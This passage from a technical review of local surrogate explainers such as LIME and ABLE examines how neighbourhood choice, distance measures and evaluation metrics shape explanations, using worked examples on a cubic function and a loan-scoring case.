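ABLE was tested on six public datasets, covering credit default, income, breast cancer, mushrooms, cars and forest cover. Three neural networks were trained on each dataset: an ordinary one and two designed for tabular data, TabNet and TabTransformer. The experiment explained 100 test instances per dataset and was repeated with ten random seeds. The baselines were LIME, GLIME, CALIME and US-LIME, which favours samples for which the model's prediction is uncertain.

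They measured fidelity by R². For stability, they added slight noise to the instance and compared the five most important features before and after, using the Jaccard index. The averages over all 18 networks are:

| Method | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with etDF | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.901 |
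| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| US-LIME | 0.516 | 0.880 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |

The best of ABLE's four versions, chosen separately for each network, had higher fidelity than every baseline on 16 of the 18 networks. The exceptions were TabNet on the income data, where LIME reached 0.946 and ABLE at most 0.874, and TabNet on the car data. Choosing the best version each time favours ABLE. The version that uses only queries, which is the fair comparison with LIME, beat every baseline on 12 of the 18 networks.

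The fidelity gap is large, but Khadka and colleagues drew the test points for each baseline from that method's own neighbourhood, so the averages compare fits on different regions. The stability gap is small, and GLIME is slightly more stable than the query-only version of ABLE, although Khadka and colleagues state that every version of ABLE is more stable than the baselines. The stability score is barely informative on the car data, which has only six features. Any two lists of five share at least four, so the score can't fall below 0.67.

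ABLE depends much less on the size of its starting region than LIME does on its kernel width. Increasing the radius from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered average fidelity only from 0.908 to 0.890, presumably because the attacks move the points to the boundary wherever they start. The number of starting points mattered more. Using 50 instead of 150 lowered fidelity to 0.840.

On the ordinary networks, ABLE took 0.12 seconds per explanation with FGSM and 2.1 with HopSkipJump, while LIME took 0.11. The paper lists 300 queries for ABLE with FGSM, against LIME's usual 5,000, but 300 is only the number of points in the regression. It leaves out the work the attacks do to compute gradients and test whether the class has changed.

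The coefficients also mean something different from LIME's, because the regression uses only predicted classes. If a flat surface separates the pairs perfectly, the fit keeps improving however steep the surrogate becomes, so the size of the coefficients depends on the regression's penalty. Their relative sizes show which direction the boundary faces, but not how fast the model's probability changes.

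Small changes also make little sense for categories. The mushroom and car data contain only categories, and preprocessing turns each one into a number. An attack that moves these numbers freely can produce a mushroom whose cap colour is halfway between brown and white. The boundary might also have a different direction if preprocessing had numbered the colours in another order.

### Distance measured by the model's gradients

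A program can also define distance by how much the model's output changes along a path between two inputs, instead of searching for a boundary. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) does this for a path attribution method, not for LIME. Path attribution starts from a reference input, such as a black image, and adds up the model's gradients along a path to the instance. Integrated Gradients, the best-known version, follows a straight line.

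Under their distance, the length of a path γ from one input to another is

L(γ) = ∫ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt

The length of a path is the total amount by which the model's output rises and falls along it, and the distance between two inputs is the length of the shortest path between them. For the cubic f(x) = x³ − 3x, the path from 0.9 to 1.1 crosses a flat trough and has a length of 0.06. The path from 2.9 to 3.1 has a length of 4.8, although both pairs of inputs are 0.2 apart in Euclidean distance.

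Salek and Enguehard argue that a straight path can collect large gradients that have little to do with the instance, and that a path through flatter regions avoids this. They compared several methods on 100 photographs by hiding the pixels each method ranked highest. Across different amounts of hiding, the network's probability for the correct class fell by an average of 0.27 with their method and 0.21 with Integrated Gradients. Their method took about 14 minutes per explanation, and Integrated Gradients took about one second.

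They left LIME out of the comparison because they consider it close to KernelSHAP, which they included. The results therefore don't show whether such a distance would improve a local surrogate, and there is reason to doubt that it would. The distance between two inputs is zero if they are connected by a path along which the output never changes, however different the inputs are. A LIME kernel based on this distance would favour samples with nearly the same output as the instance, so a narrow kernel would leave little variation for the surrogate to explain.

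### A change of class or a change in output?

A surrogate fitted at the decision boundary describes what would change the predicted class, which can differ from how the output varies near the instance. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and an applicant with an income of 30 thousand and a debt of 32 thousand scores 0.30. Near this applicant, each extra thousand of income adds 0.005 to the score, and small changes in debt have no effect. But if the debt falls below 25 thousand, the score jumps by 0.40 and the bank approves the applicant.

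A surrogate fitted closely around the applicant gives income a small positive coefficient and debt a coefficient of zero. In a surrogate fitted at the nearest boundary, which is 7 away at a debt of 25, debt is the feature that matters. An applicant who wants the loan needs the second explanation, because getting it through income alone would take another 40,000. Someone checking why two similar applicants have slightly different scores needs the first explanation.

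The two kinds of surrogate agree more closely for simple models. If the black-box model is a logistic regression with coefficients w, its gradient at any input is f(1 − f)·w. The features have the same relative importance everywhere, but the size of their effects varies. At the boundary, where f is 0.5, the gradient is 0.25w. For an applicant with a score of 0.95, it is 0.0475w, so an explanation taken from the boundary would overstate the effect of a small change about fivefold.

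Most published definitions of a local explanation refer to the instance. Plumb and colleagues say it describes how the prediction changes when the input changes slightly. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) treats gradient-based explanations as linear classifiers on a small ball centred on the instance, and describes LIME's as similar in form. By these definitions, Local Surrogate and ABLE explain the model's behaviour somewhere other than around the instance.

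Laugel and colleagues reply that the surrogate's purpose is to approximate the decision boundary, even though they measure its quality around the instance. That aim is reasonable when the person affected sees only a decision, but harder to defend when the score itself has consequences, such as setting the interest rate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the choice of neighbourhood as an assumption that studies should report along with the explanation, and this clearly applies to a surrogate centred on the boundary.

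One compromise is to keep the region centred on the instance but base its size on the boundary. *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations* (Jia, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) describes a sampler that draws points from a ball extending to the nearest training case with a different predicted class. This works best with few features. If the boundary is flat and the ball's radius is twice the distance to it, 20% of the ball lies beyond the boundary with 2 features, 4% with 10, and 0.15% with 30. With 30 features, a sample of 1,000 points would contain only one or two from the other class.

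### Where Euclidean distance remains

Most of these methods still use Euclidean distance at some stage. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), LORE counts mismatches for categorical features and uses normalised Euclidean distance for numerical ones.

| Method | Use of Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Local Surrogate | Searches for the boundary in growing balls, then samples from a ball around the point it finds |
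| LORE | Ranks candidates partly by normalised Euclidean distance |
| MAPLE | None in the weights |
| MASALA | Compares values on one feature at a time |
| ABLE | Draws starting points from a ball of radius 0.2 |
| Least-resistance paths, small models | Links each point to its 15 nearest Euclidean neighbours before searching for a path |

Local Surrogate's search for the decision boundary is less reliable in many dimensions. With 30 features, a search that draws a few hundred points at a time would often miss the boundary until its radius was nearly twice the true distance to it. Measured along the boundary, a boundary point found at that radius would be separated from the nearest one by about 1.7 times the true distance. If the boundary curves, the surrogate could describe the wrong part of it. Laugel and colleagues state that suitable settings, such as the number of points per step, guarantee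 a point close to the nearest part of the boundary, but the number of points required grows quickly with the number of features.

The nearest boundary also depends on the features' units. For the refused applicant, the boundary is 7 away along debt and 40 away along income when both are in thousands. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands, the boundary would be only 4 away along income, and Local Surrogate would explain the refusal by income instead of debt. Standardising the features would remove this dependence.

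## How can one tell whether a neighbourhood was well chosen?

A fidelity score alone cannot show whether a neighbourhood was well chosen, because measuring local fidelity requires choosing a test region, which raises the same question of which region matters. Choosing the test region for an independent reason, such as the decision the explanation will inform, avoids this circularity.

### Two surrogates that swap rank

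For the cubic f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0, a narrow neighbourhood gave a line with a slope of −2.25 and a wide one gave a slope of +9. To compare the two lines, we can draw test points evenly between −r and r. A line through the origin with slope b then has a mean squared error of

r⁶/7 − 2(3 + b)r⁴/5 + (3 + b)²r²/3

The square root of this is the typical error:

| Test radius r | Typical error, slope −2.25 | Typical error, slope +9 |
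|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 11.2 |

The ranking reverses at a radius of 3.26. The line with the lowest squared error on any region is the one fitted to points from that region, so a comparison favours the method whose samples most resemble the test points. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, drew even their fresh test points from the Gaussian that LEMON and HF-LIME sample, which put LIME at a disadvantage. Laugel and colleagues' scores for Local Surrogate similarly depend on the radius of their test balls.

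Another common measure, infidelity, has the same problem. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it, the test subtracts a random perturbation I from the instance and compares the change that the explanation φ predicts with the actual change:

E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Least-squares regression on the test's perturbations gives the φ that minimises this. For the cubic at 0, with Gaussian perturbations of standard deviation s, this φ is 3s² − 3, which is also the surrogate's slope.

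### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the black-box model f with a linear function. The explainers differ in the neighbourhood they use and in the loss function that measures their error, with some matching f's outputs and others its gradients.

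Their "no free lunch" theorem uses the distance between f and the family G of simple models:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs of the loss between f and g ]

The theorem states that if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G). The proof builds this second neighbourhood from points on the straight line between the instance and the input where g* has its largest loss. The largest loss on this line is therefore the largest loss of g* anywhere, which can't be below the minimum that defines d(f, G).

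For the cubic with inputs between −3 and 3, the line with the smallest maximum absolute error has a slope of 3.75 and is off by at most 6.75. The line with slope −2.25, which fits well near 0, is off by 24.75 at x = 3.

The theorem concerns the largest loss, not the average. The second neighbourhood extends to the worst input, which may be far from the instance and unrealistic, so a user may have no reason to care about it. The theorem also doesn't show that another explanation would do better there. If f belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem is uninformative. So although the theorem rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere for a complex model, it doesn't help a bank choose between two sensible neighbourhoods of one applicant.

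Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a check called model recovery, under which the explanation should reproduce f if f is simple enough to belong to G. For a linear model of continuous features, methods that add noise to the instance return the model's coefficients. The version of LIME they analyse, which sets features to zero, returns each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. The check can therefore rule out some kinds of perturbation. It can't determine the neighbourhood's width, which Han and colleagues leave to the context, because adding noise recovers a linear model at every width.

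### Starting from the purpose

*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem. A customer refused credit may want to know how they differ from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator examining the same model may be looking for discrimination. The two need different information from the model.

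To show how much explainers differ, they applied six of them to one instance of the half-moons data and plotted where each one queried the same neural network:

| Explainer | Where it samples | How it weights samples |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A Gaussian around the instance | Euclidean distance |
| Local Surrogate | A ball around the nearest point found with the other class | Equally |
| LEAP | A Gaussian within a lower-dimensional space fitted to nearby data | Distance within that space |
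| PALEX | Copies of the instance with some features replaced by values from the data | How often the two inputs share frequent patterns in the data |
| LORE | Both sides of the nearby boundary | Equally |
| KernelSHAP | Combinations of kept and replaced features | Shapley weights |

The first row describes an option in the LIME package, not its default.

Poyiadzi and colleagues also show that LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations of one random forest prediction on the Adult census data, but a single case can't show how common such conflicts are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a broader comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, across six methods and four tasks. According to the survey, we can learn about the model from a disagreement only when the methods share the same settings, including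 the perturbation distribution, because otherwise the disagreement reflects the settings.

A precise purpose can define a test region, but "explain this score" is too vague to do so. If the applicant earning 40,000 asks whether earning up to 5,000 more would raise their score, the region is incomes from 40,000 to 45,000 with everything else unchanged. A regulator might instead need a region of realistic applicants whose other features vary together.

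### Low error and low R²

Even within a fixed region, the choice of error measure can change how well a surrogate appears to fit. Suppose the outputs of f near one applicant average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A surrogate that always returns 0.70 has a typical error of only 0.02, but its R² is 0 because it reproduces none of the variation.

Near a second applicant, f's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.30, so a surrogate with an R² of 0.75 has a typical error of 0.15. The constant surrogate has a squared error 56 times smaller, but it gives no information about which features matter.

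R² can mislead in the opposite direction. If f varies by only 0.001, R² can be near zero even when the errors are too small to affect any decision, so it is best to report both numbers.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, show another way measures can conflict. They require a surrogate to use at most k features and to match f exactly at the instance. They also measure its relevance error, which is how far f's output differs from its output at the instance, across inputs where the surrogate gives the same output as it does at the instance. LIME sometimes fitted the neighbourhood better on average than their methods, because it doesn't have to match f at the instance, but their methods had lower relevance error. Their framework was designed to reduce relevance error, so this comparison favours it.

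A surrogate's fidelity error and relevance error are provably linked closely only in small neighbourhoods. If each of its k yes-or-no features changes with probability q, the relevance error is at most the fidelity error divided by (1 − q)ᵏ. With five features, this limit is about 1.3 times the fidelity error when q is 5%, but 32 times when q is 50%.

### What each test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
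|---|---|---|
| Weighted R² | Whether the surrogate fits its own neighbourhood | Whether that neighbourhood suits the question |
| Fidelity on a separate region | Whether the surrogate predicts f where the user needs it to | How it does anywhere else |
| Stability across seeds | Whether the sampling noise is small | Whether the coefficients are right |
| Recovery of known features | Whether the explainer finds the features a simple model uses | Whether it would do so for a complex model |
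| Feature removal | Whether replacing highly ranked features changes the output | Whether other replacements would give the same result |
| User studies | Whether people find the explanation clear or useful | Whether it matches the model, unless the task checks this |

Weighted R² is easy to over-interpret. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to fault detection in energy systems. It averages R² over each instance's own perturbations and treats a high value as evidence that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour.

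The cubic at x = 3 shows why this can fail. With the default width and samples centred on the training average, the surrogate's slope was 9.1, although the derivative is 24. Its weighted R² is 0.77, which looks fairly good. But if the user wants to know what happens when x changes by up to 0.5, the surrogate should be tested on points spread evenly from 2.5 to 3.5. Its R² on those points is −0.01, slightly worse than always predicting their average output.

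Weighted R² can also be high because of overfitting. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations don't hold back any perturbations for testing. Even if f's outputs were unrelated to the p features, a regression fitted to n equally weighted samples would have an average R² of p/(n − 1). This is 0.002 for 12 features and 5,000 samples, but 0.44 for 12 features and 28 samples.

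Tests with known answers avoid some of these problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends one by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a word in the training texts as a shortcut, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explainer ranks it near the top. The test establishes which feature matters, but not how large its local effect should be. We know the cubic's formula, for example, but still have to choose between reporting −3, its derivative at 0, and +9, its broad trend.

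The result of a feature-removal test depends on how the test removes a feature. Suppose f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the instance is (0.1, 1). Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 0.3, and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 1, so x₂ seems more important. Adding the same small amount of noise to each feature makes x₁ seem three times as important as x₂.

Han and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy for 100 cases, altered the features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed. If a ranking is good, the output should change little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and three similar methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise, two methods based on gradients near the instance did best. They conclude that the type of perturbation in the test determines which method performs well.

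Removing features also creates unrealistic inputs, so a large change in the prediction may only show that the model handles such inputs badly. A test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) avoids this by training a new model on data without the highly ranked features and measuring how much accuracy drops. Retraining takes far more computation, and the new model isn't the one the user wanted to explain. If two features carry the same information and only one is removed, the new model can also use the other and lose little accuracy.

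User studies can favour explanations that match people's expectations, as in the small study where participants rated GLIME above LIME. A stronger design would ask people to use the explanation to predict the model's outputs for new cases. The researchers would still have to choose those cases, which also means choosing a region.

The results of these tests often conflict because each test measures something different. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found that the method that ranks highest on one faithfulness measure often ranks lowest on another.

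### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

Repeating an explanation with new seeds measures its random variation, but not its distance from the right answer. For the cubic at x = 3, increasing the perturbations from 5,000 to 500,000 would reduce the variation between runs about tenfold, but the slopes would still cluster around 9.1 rather than the correct 24.

A method that returns zero for every coefficient is perfectly stable, but its explanations contain no information about the model. A strong ridge penalty pushes the coefficients close to zero, and GLIME-Binomial may do the same at very small widths.

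In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation can be faithful and stable but still trivial. They call an explanation informative if adding it to f's output at the instance reduces the complexity of the set of functions that f could be. They prove that the gradient at a single point isn't informative if f could be any differentiable function, because a function can have a given gradient at one point and do almost anything a short distance away.

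The gradient becomes informative if f's steepness and curvature are limited. Without a limit on curvature, we can't bound the effect of a change of any size from the slope alone. Suppose a score rises by 0.005 for each extra thousand of income, and this slope changes by at most 0.0002 per thousand. An increase of h thousand then changes the score by 0.005h, give or take at most 0.0001h². For five thousand, that is 0.025, give or take at most 0.0025.

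Günther and colleagues also suggest that developers could state a region over which an explanation holds. Their proofs about gradients don't directly cover a surrogate fitted over a wide neighbourhood, because its coefficients depend on outputs throughout that neighbourhood. But stating a region would help for such a surrogate too, because users could test whether the explanation holds there.

### A 2026 comparison on tabular data

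In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures the change in the model's output. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model, then sorted the models into ten groups by predictive performance.

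They measured faithfulness by how well each explanation's scores correlated with the changes in output when features were replaced, from −1 to 1. They measured sensitivity by how much the explanation changed when the instance moved slightly. The table gives the range of the ten group averages, for cases that all three models classified correctly:

| Explainer | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Worst-case sensitivity (lower is better) |
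|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.63 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 1.34 to 3.08 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 5.89 |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that LIME has low faithfulness but is the most robust of the three methods. The robustness claim is supported mainly by the worst-case figures, since Feature Ablation has lower average sensitivity than LIME in five of the ten groups.

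The faithfulness ranking is partly circular. Pereira and colleagues point out that Feature Ablation and the faithfulness measure both work by replacing features, which can raise the correlation. Their other faithfulness measure, selectivity, replaces features in order of importance and hardly separates the three methods. In one typical group, LIME scores 0.495, KernelSHAP 0.500 and Feature Ablation 0.488.

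LIME's settings could explain both its low faithfulness and its robustness. It ran with a kernel width of 0.1 and 200 Gaussian perturbations, while the datasets had 92.5 features on average. The paper doesn't state the spread of the perturbations or the distance measure. With Euclidean distance and 92 features, the typical weights would be:

| Standard deviation of the noise on each feature | Typical weight |
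|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero |
| 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.014 | 0.41 |

In the first two cases, a typical ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients almost to zero. In the third, the weights are reasonable, but the samples are so close to the instance that the outputs of tree-based models would hardly change, which also gives coefficients near zero. Such explanations would look robust if the sensitivity scores don't adjust for the size of the coefficients. But they would do badly on a test that replaces whole features, because that test measures the effect of much larger changes than LIME sampled.

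The small number of perturbations is also a problem. With 92 features and 200 equally weighted samples, an unpenalised regression would have an average R² of 0.46 even if the outputs were unrelated to the features. The largest dataset has 1,776 features, far more than the 200 samples. KernelSHAP also used 200 samples, which may partly explain its high sensitivity.

Pereira and colleagues suggest that the kernel width may explain why LIME's faithfulness varies so much, and they limit their conclusion about its reliability to the kernel parameters they tested. Their ranking compares three specific configurations, and a different width could change LIME's place in it.

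### A short procedure

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* ends with a ten-item reporting checklist, offered as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It includes the model output being explained, the reference value, the perturbation distribution, the number of samples, the seeds, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. The items don't name the kernel width or the effective number of samples, but both matter for a local surrogate. With these added, the checklist suggests five steps:

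1. **State the question.** Specify whether the explanation concerns the score or the predicted class, and which changes to the input matter. This defines the test region before anyone sees the coefficients.
2. **Name all four neighbourhood choices.** Report the representation (including any reference value), the sampling distribution, the distance and the kernel width. "Default settings" isn't enough.
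3. **Vary the width.** Refit the surrogate at several widths, such as half and double the original. If only the weights change, this needs no new queries. Report any coefficient that changes sign or moves a lot.
4. **Report the effective number of samples at each width.** Compare it with the number of coefficients, since a regression with few samples per coefficient can fit noise.
5. **Test on the region from step 1.** Draw new points there, query f, and report both the typical error and R².

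For the cubic at x = 3, steps 3 and 4 would show the unpenalised slope still rising as the kernel narrows and the effective sample size shrinks, which suggests the program is sampling in the wrong place. Drawing the samples around the instance instead, with a standard deviation of 0.3, gives a slope of 24.3. On the test region from 2.5 to 3.5, R² rises from −0.01 to 0.99.
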